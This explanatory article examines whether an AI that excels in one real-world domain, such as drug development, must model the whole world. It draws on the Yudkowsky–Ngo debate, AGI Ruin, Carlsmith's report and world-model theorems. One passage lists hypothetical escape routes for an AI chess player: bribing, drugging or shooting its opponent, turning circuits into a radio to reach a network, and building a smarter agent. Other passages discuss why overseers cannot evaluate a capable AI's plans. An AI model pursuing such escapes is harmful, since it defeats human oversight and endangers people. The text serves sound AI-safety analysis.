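# Does excelling at one real-world domain require modeling the whole world?

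## What counts as a domain, a planner and a world model

AI researchers disagree about how much a system has to know about everything else to be very good at one thing. Some writers on AI risk hold that every field of real work is connected to the rest of the world, so a system that keeps getting better at medicine, trading or engineering must eventually model physics, people and institutions too. Others reply that skilled planners succeed by leaving most of the world out of their models. The question is older than AI, and economists and decision theorists worked on versions of it decades ago. Much of the dispute arises because people use a few key words differently, and a worked example helps to clarify what they mean.

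### From a molecule to a price

Suppose a company asks an AI system for a drug against ovarian cancer. Executives racing to build superintelligent AI often promise that it will cure cancer, but Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, disputes this in the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*. Whoever is right, finding the drug is a useful test case because the task looks narrow at first.

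The first task is chemical, because the system needs a molecule, or an engineered cell, that attaches to something on the tumour. Tightness of binding is easy to score, but *Gaps and paths forward in cancer pharmacology and translational research* points out that even drugs that bind their target ideally can fail in patients. Generate Biomedicines, a protein-design company in Massachusetts, therefore judged GB-5267, an AI-designed treatment that doctors grow from the patient's own immune cells, on more than binding. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Generate's GB-5267* (2026), the company ranked it on whether the cells kill, multiply and persist. Planning for those results involves the patient's body as well as the molecule. The first patient received the treatment on October 1, 2026.

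The plan also needs volunteers. The GB-5267 trial is to enrol 18 people, but a first trial typically takes 20 to 100 and a final one 300 to 3,000, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. These people have to sign up, tolerate the side effects and keep coming back. If nobody is willing to stay in the trial, it yields no data, however good the drug is. Since 1962, US law has also required proof of safety and efficacy and explicit approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before a drug goes on sale (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026, *Need for NAMs*). Later rules tightened production standards, so the plan now also needs a factory that can meet them. As of October 2026, no drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval.

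The price comes last. According to *Improving the odds of drug development success through human genomics*, companies price their few successful drugs high enough to recoup the cost of their failures, and healthcare providers are the first to pay. Even a drug that works can fail at this point. Agouron Pharmaceuticals shelved Thymitaq, an experimental cancer drug that studies had shown to be "clearly active". According to the review *Drug repurposing*, it was not enough better than the alternatives to justify the investment.

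Filipova and colleagues pooled six decades of published figures on drug failures. About 91% of the candidates that entered trials in the 2010s never reached the market. Across all the decades, biological causes such as weak effect or toxicity accounted for about 77% of failures, and commercial, strategic and other causes for 23.5%. The second figure includes failures whose reasons companies never disclosed. Several of the researchers belong to groups that campaign against animal testing or develop substitutes for it, and a high biological share would support their position. The percentages measure why drugs failed, not what a planner would have needed to know.

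### The terms

A **domain** is a field of tasks with its own measure of success, such as drug design, driving or trading. The tasks alone determine which facts belong to the domain. **Off-domain knowledge** is knowledge of facts or regularities outside the domain in which performance is measured. In drug design, for example, the habits of trial volunteers are off-domain, even if the measure is "patients cured" and success depends on those habits. Otherwise, anyone could expand a domain to include whatever knowledge proved useful, and none of it would count as off-domain.

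What a system can do to score well depends on more than the measure. *Real is rich*, a short unfinished note on AI safety, makes the point with chess. As pure logic, chess consists of positions and legal moves, but at a real table a player can also annoy the opponent, bribe the referees or switch pieces while nobody is looking. The companion note *Rich domain* calls a domain "rich" when people can neither search its possibilities for all the best strategies nor easily prove from its known rules that some event is impossible. It ranks examples by richness, from tic-tac-toe as pure logic up to the real world, and places real-world tic-tac-toe above chess and go as pure logic. The dispute is about domains where the actions are physical and other people are present. Nobody in this debate thinks that a formal game demands wide knowledge, and *General intelligence*, another note of the same kind,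 treats that idea as a straw man.

*Real is rich* also notes that physical connections are everywhere, but that they matter to a planner only if it can exploit them or needs to guard against them. For example, a pebble thrown on Earth pulls on the Moon, but no agent could steer the Moon that way.

A **planner** chooses actions by their expected consequences, while a **predictor** only outputs forecasts or estimates. For example, software that scores a million molecules for binding is a predictor. It would be part of a planner if the larger system used those scores to order laboratory tests, picked hospitals for the trial and revised the plan when enrolment lagged. The distinction depends on how people connect the parts, because putting a predictor in a loop that acts on its best-scoring output makes the whole system a planner.

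Whether a system acts is separate from how much of the world it models. A chess program that searches ahead is a planner, but it models only the board. The "Scientist AI" proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would be a predictor, possibly with a very broad model. *AI and World Models* (2026) describes it as a system that would form theories about the world without acting on it, and would estimate the effects of actions that other AI systems recommend. Bengio has not said explicitly how broad its model should be, but it may include the human social and mental world.

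"World model" is the most loosely defined of the three terms. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, finds no accepted definition. Researchers use the phrase both for the part of a game-playing agent that predicts the effects of its moves and for programs that generate realistic video without representing actions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) restricts the term to a compressed model of how the physical world changes, built with finite computing power. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) defines it more broadly, as any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment and supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Zhu adds that the representation need not capture every aspect.

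The most exact version comes from Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*. Let P(s′ | s, a) be the probability that the surroundings pass into state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. A world model is any approximation P̂ whose error has a known bound:

|P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)| ≤ ε

For a cancer patient, s might be today's tumour size and blood counts, a the dose, and s′ the same measurements a month later. Knowing today's tumour size does not count as having a world model, because a world model must predict how a dose would change the patient's state.

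Here **world model** means whatever in a system lets it predict how its surroundings change, including in response to its actions. Richens and colleagues' definition also requires predicting change, but it limits the size of the errors, which this one does not. The model need not be a separate, identifiable component. "World" means only the system's own surroundings. For a chess program those are the board and pieces, so a system can have an excellent world model that contains no information about the wider world.

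### Three claims of different strength

Arguments about narrow and general systems often slide between three claims:

- (a) Some off-domain knowledge helps.
- (b) The best attainable performance needs much off-domain knowledge.
- (c) A system pushed toward the best performance will in fact acquire a general model of physics, people and institutions.

One useful fact from outside the domain is enough to make claim (a) true. In the Thymitaq case, a drug designer who knew how sponsors compare a new drug with existing treatments could have dropped the candidate sooner.

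Claim (b) is about the task. If it is true, no system without broad knowledge can perform above a certain level, however it was built. It does not follow from (a), because the helpful facts might be few or might help only slightly.

Claim (c) is about what happens to a system under pressure to improve, and it does not follow from (b). Training might stall far below the ceiling. Someone outside the system might also hold the knowledge. For example, a drug company employs lawyers, and a chemist there can work from their one-page summary of the rules without learning any law. Also, not every case of (c) would support the reasoning behind it. A system that learns from biology papers may pick up a fair amount about people because people wrote the papers, whether or not the biology required it.

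To exclude such accidents, the **whole-world claim** adds a reason to (c). The claim is that a planner cannot keep improving in a real-world domain without coming to model physics, people and institutions generally. "Keep improving" leaves open how far a system could get before it needed such a model. "Generally" means the model would also help with questions unrelated to the task, so the cancer-drug planner could make a decent guess about, say, a housing market. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which calls for a moratorium on frontier AI, holds a version of the claim. Its *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* describes medical facts as "shadows cast by a larger world".

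The **partial-model view** is that top performance in many domains needs only a small, well-chosen model. Someone who holds this view can fully accept (a), but denies (b) for many domains, though perhaps not all, and therefore denies the reason for expecting (c). "Small" means small relative to the world, so a model of human cell biology good enough to design drugs might be enormous and still be partial.

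Whether (c) is true matters a good deal to writers on AI risk. If it is, developers cannot make a powerful system safe by giving it a narrow job, because pursuing that job far enough would lead the system to model the people and institutions around it. Confining a system to one subject may offer some protection if (c) is false.

### Stored, inferable and used

A system can have a fact in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) separates explicit belief, where the mind holds a representation of the fact, from implicit belief, where the mind can quickly derive the fact from something it represents explicitly. For example, most people have stored the fact that there are eight planets, and they can immediately derive from it that there are fewer than eleven, which hardly anyone has stored. Either kind of belief can go unused until it is needed for reasoning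 or planning.

The fact that a regulator must approve the drug is *stored* if the drug planner holds it directly. It is *inferable* if the planner could work it out from other information it has, such as records in which drugs with poor trial results never go on sale. It is *used* if it changes what the planner does, such as which trial it proposes.

It is hard to tell from a system's behaviour what it stores. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) studies words that a language model recognises, and can produce after a small hint about their form, but cannot produce on demand. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the fact. Behaviour can also suggest a stored rule where there is none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a chess program that nearly always brings its queen out early, although its code contains neither a rule to do so nor anything from which such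 a rule quickly follows.

Models can infer a surprising amount from indirect data. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers trained GPT-3.5, already an older OpenAI model at the time, on distances between known cities and an unnamed "City 50337". They left out every known city within 2,000 kilometres and added noise to the distances. No training document said where the place was, but the trained model could often identify it as Paris and answer questions about its country and food. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models learning complex structures. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) also found a difference between larger and smaller models. GPT-4o could use descriptions of fictitious chatbots it had learned earlier to work out which one had produced a piece of text, and the smaller GPT-4o mini could not. What can be inferred therefore depends on the model as well as the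 data. These models are far behind those of late 2026, so their failures are weak evidence about present limits.

Systems often fail to use information they contain. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, tested nine leading models on 2,005 decisions about cancer care. In 3% to 9% of the items, a model wrote the correct next step in its reasoning but did not give it as its answer. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a starker result for Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. A simple classifier that read the model's internal states separated hazardous medical cases from harmless ones almost perfectly, scoring 98.2% on a standard measure of ranking accuracy (AUROC), while the model's own answers caught 45.1% of the hazards. The study reports a gap of 53 points, but this is only a rough indication because the two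 percentages measure different things. The model also may not have the information in a form it could act on, since the classifier's success shows only that an outsider can extract it.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tried to measure the difference between lacking a fact and failing to use it. Their agent, the open model gpt-oss-20b, had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. From the model's internal states they estimated where it "believed" it was, and from its choices they estimated how much it valued each position. They then split the expected loss from each move, Δ, into two parts:

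Δ = R + I

R is the value lost because the agent did not take the best move given its own beliefs. I is the value lost because those beliefs left its true position uncertain. When the researchers forced a move before any reasoning, R made up about two thirds of the loss, 0.467 out of 0.681. After reasoning, R fell to 0.268 and I rose from 0.214 to 0.314, so the agent acted more in line with its beliefs even though those beliefs, as far as the researchers could decode them, had become vaguer. The split is rough, because before reasoning the estimated values predicted only 29.2% of the agent's moves in held-out positions, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Some failures to act on beliefs can be seen without these estimates. In three of them, the model walked into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly reported that the wall blocked the direction it had chosen.

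## The argument that plans in one domain depend on the whole world

The case for the whole-world claim usually appears in pieces, in essays and recorded conversations about AI risk. Put together, it needs five premises:

1. Actions in a domain have effects outside it.
2. Some of those effects come back and change how well the planner does.
3. Better plans exploit the helpful effects and avoid the harmful ones.
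4. Pressure for performance therefore selects systems that represent these effects.
5. Together, the representations add up to a general model of physics, people and institutions.

A drug trial shows how the steps connect. Weekly hospital visits take volunteers away from work (1), so some drop out and the trial yields less data (2). A better plan requires fewer visits (3). Developers who keep whichever planner completes the most trials will end up with one that represents people's working lives (4). Once the planner has learned similar things about regulators, factories and insurers, its model would also help with questions unrelated to medicine (5).

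### How well each premise holds

The first premise is that every output of an AI has effects in the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argued this in September 2021 while debating AI risk in a series of online chats with Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI. Yudkowsky held that it applies even if an AI's designers describe its job as solving intellectual problems. The premise is true, but it covers effects of any size, including negligible ones.

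Whether the effects come back depends on how developers measure success. If they score molecules by binding strength in a simulation, nothing that happens to a volunteer can change the score, but much of it could change a count of cured patients. The second premise therefore holds for only some measures, even within drug design. It also doesn't establish how much the returning effects matter. Biology was by far the most common cause of the drug failures that Filipova and colleagues counted, so a planner might lose far more to biological problems than to anything outside biology.

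The third premise is true of the best possible plan almost by definition, because a plan that accounts for a relevant effect can do at least as well as one that ignores it. But someone other than the planner can account for the effect. In a follow-up conversation (Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021), Ngo thought humans would do whatever early AI systems could not, and Yudkowsky expected industries that are "mostly human plus one thing that pre-AGI does" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). For example, staff at a drug company can telephone trial volunteers who miss appointments. The planner can also enrol more volunteers than it needs, which protects the trial even if the planner doesn't know why people leave.

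Ngo questioned the fourth premise most. Using the two men's running example of nanoengineering, the design of machines at the scale of molecules, he asked how much extra reward an AI would get from starting to model humans, compared with getting better at nanoengineering. As long as getting better at nanoengineering earns more reward, training will favour that. Yudkowsky replied that evolution selected humans for chipping flint handaxes and scheming against rivals, not for building nuclear reactors, yet the same genes later enabled them to build reactors. He may be right, but this is a different argument. It suggests that the ability to model people arrives as a by-product of learning something else, not that training would reward it directly.

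Training also optimises for the score that developers choose, which may not reflect what they want. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, gave an example from protein design in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). Suppose developers train a model to minimise the average squared error in the positions of all the atoms in an enzyme. Most of those atoms are in the middle, so training mainly reduces errors there, although the engineer cares only about a few atoms at the binding site. Soares used the example to argue that a working plan has to concentrate on the questions that matter, but it also shows how training can miss an effect that matters to the user. Slow effects are especially easy to miss because, as Ngo noted in a later write-up of his views, long-term feedback from the real world takes a long time to collect.

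The fifth premise looks the weakest. A planner could learn the dropout rate, the regulator's deadlines and the factory's tolerances as separate facts that help with drug trials but not with the housing market. Yudkowsky expects such facts to merge because hard problems contain many subproblems, and patterns that overlap and fit together can solve a lot of them at once. He thinks a search will usually find those patterns before it finds a separate solution to each subproblem. Ngo accepts something close to this. He thinks a system memorising more and more patterns has to start understanding them abstractly, and that patterns drawn from the real world gradually produce a world model. Neither estimates how many separate facts a system would have to handle before a general model became more efficient.

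Not all writers who defend the conclusion rely on these premises. Some base their argument on the effects of plans, some on the information about the wider world in a domain's data, and some on skills that different domains share.

### The consequence version

The argument from effects uses all five premises. Its most vivid illustration is a chess game at a real table, described in *Almost all real-world domains are rich*, an unfinished page on Arbital, a site about AI alignment and other subjects. A player could pick a move likely to fool this particular opponent, try to cause a memory lapse, or offer candy or a promise to lose future games. The player could also drug or shoot the opponent, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated. A much more elaborate option is to make some badly designed circuits act as a radio, get onto a nearby wireless network and build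 a smarter agent there. That agent would use molecular nanotechnology to make the universe look as if the player had won. The last option is to achieve whatever winning was supposed to achieve in some entirely different way.

Nearly all of these options need knowledge from outside chess, such as psychology, pharmacology or electronics. But the list doesn't show that a player who keeps improving must find them. A program that can only send legal moves cannot bribe anyone. It could still choose moves that suit the opponent's psychology, but chess engines already beat every human without doing so.

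Arbital's precise claim is also weaker than the whole-world claim. It proposes assigning a probability of at least one third to a superintelligence being "cognitively uncontainable" if its options are more complicated than reporting which statements follow from the standard axioms of set theory. "Cognitively uncontainable" means that humans could not foresee all the strategies the system might use. A system could meet that definition by using one unforeseen strategy from outside the domain, while knowing little else about the world.

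Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* applies similar reasoning to plans that would decide humanity's future. He argues that an AI smarter than people in some domain will consider options that they do not (item 28). He also argues that nobody can judge the consequences of the AI's outputs by inspecting the outputs, because the consequences depend on a world that people only partly understand (item 29). Item 30 is about a "pivotal act", an action large enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. Yudkowsky argues that if people cannot already carry out such an act, the AI's plan for it must draw on things about the world that people do not know.

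Items 28 and 29 describe the limits of human overseers, and both could be true of an AI with narrow knowledge. Only item 30 requires the AI to know something about the world, and at minimum the AI need only know that a certain sequence of actions leads to the wanted result.

*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) reports the views of eight Google DeepMind alignment researchers on each item. Item 28 was among those they agreed with most. One strongly agreed with item 29, especially where people cannot easily observe the consequences or trace them to a cause, while another thought overseers might evaluate the AI's reasoning instead. The researchers disagreed about item 30. One rejected it because checking a plan is easier than producing one, and another because of the idea of a pivotal act. The researchers warned that their ratings often mixed agreement with a statement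 and agreement about how much risk it implied. The sample is also small and comes from a single team.

Soares, who moderated the 2021 conversation, offered a better argument for breadth by imagining a plan for founding a company that would succeed virtually every time, whatever obstacles arose. The plan would need ways of correcting course, including superhumanly good methods for analysing competitors' psychology. If success means near-certainty of beating rivals who adapt, knowledge of people does seem necessary. But most domains reward much less than near-certainty. Most drug candidates fail, so a company that doubled the usual success rate would be far ahead while still far from certain of success. Soares also noted that replanning as events unfold is easier than predicting them all in advance, so feedback can replace some of the foresight.

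### The inference version

A second argument starts from evidence. In a September 2025 note, MIRI describes "shadows cast by a larger world" and argues that an AI cannot get arbitrarily better at reasoning about medicine without starting to infer that world. This would apply even to a predictor that never acts, because the pressure comes from having to explain the data. If trial records show that patients miss more visits in late December, a predictor that infers the existence of holidays can forecast the gaps, even though no record mentions holidays. GPT-3.5 made an inference of this kind when it identified Paris from a list of distances.

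In principle, a reasoner can learn a lot from little data. *AGI Ruin* states the limit: each bit of information that a reasoner could not already predict can eliminate at most half the probability of all the hypotheses under consideration. Twenty such bits could therefore narrow about a million equally likely hypotheses down to one. But data can only separate hypotheses that predict different data. If H₁ and H₂ are two accounts of the wider world and D is the medical data, then by Bayes' rule:

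P(H₁ | D) / P(H₂ | D) = [P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

When both accounts predict the same medical data, the first factor on the right equals 1 and the odds don't change. For example, two theories of how insurers set prices might predict exactly the same tumour measurements. A system then couldn't work out which theory is right from any number of tumour measurements, however intelligent it was, but it might be able to from billing records. How much of the world a system can infer therefore depends on which parts of the world shaped its data, and protein structures probably reflect institutions less than hospital records do.

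MIRI's wording allows for a long stretch of narrow progress, because the word "arbitrarily" makes this a claim about the limit and the note gives no rate at which wider knowledge would appear. MIRI suggests that an AI trained only on medical facts might produce cures for cancer and many age-related disorders before it showed the first warning signs. It expects programming, human psychology and game theory to make an AI dangerous sooner than medicine would. Part of its concern is that ordinary medical papers mention the wider world and reveal a good deal about their authors. If an AI learned psychology from those passages, that would not show that medicine requires psychology.

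The psychiatrist Scott Alexander takes the inference argument to its extreme in a commentary on the 2021 debate, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He imagines "GPT-∞", a text predictor like GPT-3 but infinitely good at prediction. If someone asked it to continue a story about a malevolent superintelligence in the present situation, it would correctly describe what that superintelligence would do, so it must contain an accurate model of one. This is convincing for text, because people write about everything and a perfect predictor of their writing would have to model whatever they write about, but the argument does not carry over to a predictor of tumour growth.

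### The shared-machinery version

The third argument relies on the overlap between tasks, rather than on consequences or traces in the data. In the 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky compared narrow AI to a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. A system trained to drive red cars very well will also be able to drive blue cars, even if it has never encountered one, because the two tasks have so much in common. Similarly, Yudkowsky expects that an AI able to design nanomachines would by default also become superhuman at understanding and manipulating people.

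*AGI Ruin* repeats the comparison in item 8 and gives the theory behind it in item 22, where Yudkowsky proposes "a relatively simple core structure that explains why complicated cognitive machines work". He thinks this structure works in orderly environments in general, and that this is why humans, who evolved on the savannah, could later walk on the Moon.

The car comparison illustrates the idea but is not evidence for it. Driving a red car and driving a blue car are the same task because paint doesn't affect driving. The dispute is about whether designing a molecule and persuading a regulator are anywhere near as similar.

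Yudkowsky's evidence comes mainly from humans. He pointed out that the brain has a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", yet people design cars. He added that GPT-3 had generalised across subjects more than he had predicted in an earlier debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was evidence against Hanson's view, but thought it was also evidence against Yudkowsky's, because it could do a range of reasoning tasks while hardly pursuing goals.

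Ngo also explained the human case differently, attributing the gap between humans and chimpanzees to bigger brains, a rich culture, and small changes in motivation and attention that help people learn from one another. On this account, chimpanzees already have fairly general intelligence, but it never evolved to do science. Ngo imagined a species with no more general intelligence than chimpanzees, but as well adapted to abstract reasoning as chimpanzees are to physical survival, and predicted that it would be superhuman at research. Nobody can test this prediction, and Yudkowsky answered that he had trouble picturing such a species.

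Yudkowsky also argued that people who do not know how two abilities work will imagine them as more separate than they are. Ngo thought that such ignorance also makes people lump abilities together. Yudkowsky agreed that this happens, and said that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would be more inclined to assume that any sentient creature can both see and hear. If ignorance can bias people's intuitions in either direction, it does not favour either side of the argument.

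The core structure remains unspecified. Yudkowsky declined to list the abilities that general intelligence needs, saying that a correct list would help people build it. That may be responsible, but it makes item 22 hard to test. The DeepMind researchers were split on the item, but they were also judging its claim that alignment has no simple core, and their published comments address only that claim.

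Even if Yudkowsky is right, shared machinery would give a system the ability to learn about people, but not knowledge of them. A child can learn any language, but will not speak Hungarian without hearing some. Similarly, the system would neither have facts about people nor be able to infer them until it had some evidence about them. The shared-machinery version of the argument can therefore support the whole-world claim only if the system gets such evidence from somewhere.

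### What science requires

Ngo proposed mathematics as a test case, because an AI might become far better than people at proving theorems without having real-world goals. Yudkowsky conceded that he could imagine a "shallow mind" proving the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, by memorising huge numbers of proof patterns from self-play and searching very deeply. He was not sure this would work, but he could not rule it out under his model of intelligence. In a comment on Ngo's write-up, he wrote that he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ends, but not with one designing nanomachinery.

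Yudkowsky considers a system that does science harder to keep narrow than one that produces formal proofs. A computer can check a formal proof, but people have to understand and judge a scientific result. A scientific system also has to form hypotheses about the real world, so it must model at least part of that world. On many views of science, it must design experiments as well. To do that, it has to plan a set-up whose results will depend on which hypothesis is true, and estimate the value of information, which is how much learning a fact would improve a later decision.

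Ngo replied that modelling the real world is a matter of degree. Some physics equations are barely separable from mathematics, while a person moving around in a body has to model far more. He thought an AI might do good science near the mathematical end, with data more like a file of results from the Large Hadron Collider than video and sound from a body of its own. Such an AI might also have very little awareness of itself.

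Yudkowsky accepted part of this, conceding that a narrower kind of science is possible. He said that an AI working only on observations it had not influenced would be "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science". He called analysing data from a collider that the AI had neither built nor run "a structural step down". He still objected that no pivotal act uses only that ability. This objection matters to someone who hopes to save the world with a narrow AI, but it does not affect whether a system can excel at one science while modelling little else.

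When the disagreement moved to active science, Ngo thought causal influence was also a matter of degree, since good science needs much less of it than running a company does. Yudkowsky answered that the amount matters less than the underlying abilities. He said that asking people in the sixteenth century for one mRNA vaccine is not very different from asking them for a huge number, because making even the first takes all the same knowledge. The example fits technologies that fail if any part is missing better than it fits a field such as trial planning, where a slightly better understanding of volunteers can produce a slightly better trial.

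Ngo also argued that understanding can develop faster than agency, by which he roughly meant having large-scale goals and being able to pursue them for a long time. An AI trained on experiments lasting hours or days might be excellent at interpreting data but lose track of what it was doing after a week. Yudkowsky replied that, as he remembered it, researchers had trained a language model called Transformer-XL on stretches of about 380 tokens, or pieces of text, and found that it could handle about 4,000. Ngo was not surprised by a tenfold extension. If Ngo is right about agency, a system could acquire a broad world model without planning anything, in which case the consequences of its plans could not be the reason it acquired one.

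Ngo later asked Yudkowsky which mental steps inventing nanotechnology would take. Yudkowsky mentioned throwing away generalisations that had worked before, inventing new ways to represent a question, and working out which questions to ask. He said the system would have to do this in unfamiliar areas where a billion training examples would be impractical to simulate. He doubted that thoughts "too shallow to notice humans" could be enough, and asked why something that powerful would not notice that the world contains people.

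Ngo found some of this fairly persuasive. He accepted that AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, does only a small part of the work because it cannot invent new concepts. But he still expected people to find increasingly clever ways to use narrow systems. Yudkowsky's question about noticing people is weaker support for the whole-world claim, because a system could detect that people exist and still be unable to predict what they will do.

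### Where the versions come apart

In theorem proving, the shared-machinery version could be true while the consequence version is false. Suppose a system writes formal proofs, a computer checks them, and the developers reward only the proofs that pass. A proof's effects on the wider world can't change its score, so the second premise fails and the system gains nothing by representing the world. Yet Yudkowsky thinks it plausible that the reasoning behind theorem proving would generalise to chipping handaxes and manipulating humans. If it did, training on proofs alone would produce machinery that could quickly learn about people, given information about them.

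Conversely, a drug planner might need a great deal of knowledge about patients, regulators and insurers, but store it in separate components that share no method. Success would then require broad knowledge even though there was no shared core.

The table shows which arguments could give a reason to expect wider abilities or knowledge in three kinds of system.

| System | Consequence version | Inference version | Shared-machinery version |
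|---|---|---|---|
| Prover of machine-checked theorems | No | Hardly, because axioms carry few traces of the world | Possibly |
| Predictor using collider data it did not influence | Hardly, if developers score only its accuracy | Yes, but only about whatever shaped the data | Possibly |
| Planner of drug trials | Yes, if the score depends on real patients | Yes | Possibly |

Restricting what a system can do would weaken the consequence version of the argument, and restricting its data would weaken the inference version, but neither restriction would show whether the shared core exists.

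### Capability without strategic awareness

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, treated a system's understanding of power as a separate question from its capability. His report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) assessed the argument that misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe. It focused on systems with three properties, which Soares lists in his comments. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They make and carry out plans based on models of the world. They also have "strategic awareness", meaning that those models represent with reasonable accuracy the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the environment. Since the properties are separate, a system could have the first two and lack the third.

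Soares wrote that if people successfully use AI to end the period of greatest danger, the odds are about even that the AI they use is strategically aware. He put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 77% or more, so he was not inclined to play down what AI could do. A general model of people and institutions would presumably include the understanding of power that strategic awareness requires, so his even odds imply at least an even chance that a system this capable would lack such a model. However, those odds are a personal judgement and cover only the cases that go well, in which the AI may be unusually narrow.

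Carlsmith replied by describing what a narrow but capable planner might look like. He called such systems "sphexish", after the Sphex wasp, which is known for repeating a fixed routine regardless of circumstances. Squirrels, he suggested, hide nuts for the winter without taking other steps that might help them survive it. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft, carries out clever plans in the game, but its skill would not generalise to strategy elsewhere. Carlsmith asked whether someone could build nanotechnology in the same way. Soares did not expect this to be feasible, but said that if it were, it would be the best known way to save the world and should immediately become the top priority.

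A year later, Soares was still pessimistic about AI doing ambitious research. According to *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, which followed an exchange in late 2022, he sees deep reasons why training an AI to do "needle-moving" science would be dangerous. That term covers research that changes what a field can do, which leaves room for narrow systems that excel at more routine scientific work.

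## Proofs that capable agents must model their environment

The arguments so far rely on examples and analogies. Some researchers have instead tried to prove that any sufficiently capable agent must contain a model of its surroundings, however its developers built it. Such a proof would support the fourth premise, that pressure for performance selects systems that represent the effects of their actions, whether or not intelligence has a simple core. The extent of that support depends on what the proofs assume.

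### The good regulator theorem

The best-known early attempt comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered anything that keeps a system's outcomes steady, from an airport control tower to the part of a cow's brain that regulates blood temperature. They measured success by the entropy of the outcomes, where p(z) is the probability of outcome z:

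H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy is high when outcomes vary a lot and zero when the outcome is always the same. The best regulators keep the entropy of outcomes lowest.

The proof starts by supposing that, in some state of the system, one of the best regulators sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, and that the two lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability towards the action with the more common outcome would lower the entropy, so the regulator could not have been among the best. All the actions that one of the best regulators might take in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without raising the entropy. This leaves a rule that assigns one action to each state, which Conant and Ashby call a model of the system.

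Conant and Ashby's result is much weaker than their title. As Richens and colleagues point out, a rule that assigns the same action to every state also counts as a model, so a regulator can be a "model" of a system it ignores. Conant and Ashby noted that other regulators might do equally well without being models, and described these as "unnecessarily complex". Low entropy is also a poor measure of success, since a drug planner that killed every patient would have perfectly steady outcomes. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) reports that critics have complained of loose definitions and a proof that does not clearly establish the claim in the title.

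Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a replacement in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. Whenever an agent can keep a system within acceptable limits, an observer can consistently interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about its environment that it updates from sensory input. The theorem needs few assumptions, but the observer supplies the interpretation and the beliefs may be trivial, so the theorem can't show that a good regulator knows much. Virgo and colleagues use the possibility of trivial beliefs to explain why some simple artificial creatures perform tasks with no apparent model.

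### Extracting a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues prove a more substantial result, because their definition of a world model requires approximately correct predictions. Their environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. They assume that the agent always sees the current state, that the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) never change, and that any state can be reached from any other through some sequence of actions.

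A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The failure rate, δ, is the fraction by which the agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 succeeds at least 60% of the time. The theorem applies to agents that stay within some δ on every goal up to depth n.

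To extract the model, a researcher offers the agent a series of bets and watches its first move. Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes. The robot must press a red or blue button, then push the door ten times. Red wins if the door opens at most k times, and blue wins if it opens more than k times. When k is 2, blue wins 62% of the time, so the best possible agent presses blue. When k is 3, red wins 65% of the time, so the agent switches to red. The switch at three out of ten gives an estimate of 0.3, which is exactly right here. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state recovers the whole table of probabilities.

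The estimate is less precise when the agent is worse. With δ = 0.5, the robot may choose a button with only half the winning chance of the other. It could switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4.

Theorem 1 limits the error in general. Writing P for the true probability and P̂ for the estimate:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Each try adds two sub-goals, one for reaching and pushing the door and one for the result. The opening choice of button adds one more, so a depth of 51 means 25 tries. The table shows what the formula guarantees in a few cases.

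| True probability P | Depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 501 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 19,801 | 0 | 0.001 |

The third row is perhaps the most surprising. Even an agent whose chance of success is only a tenth of the best possible must encode an accurate model, if it can maintain that fraction on long enough goals.

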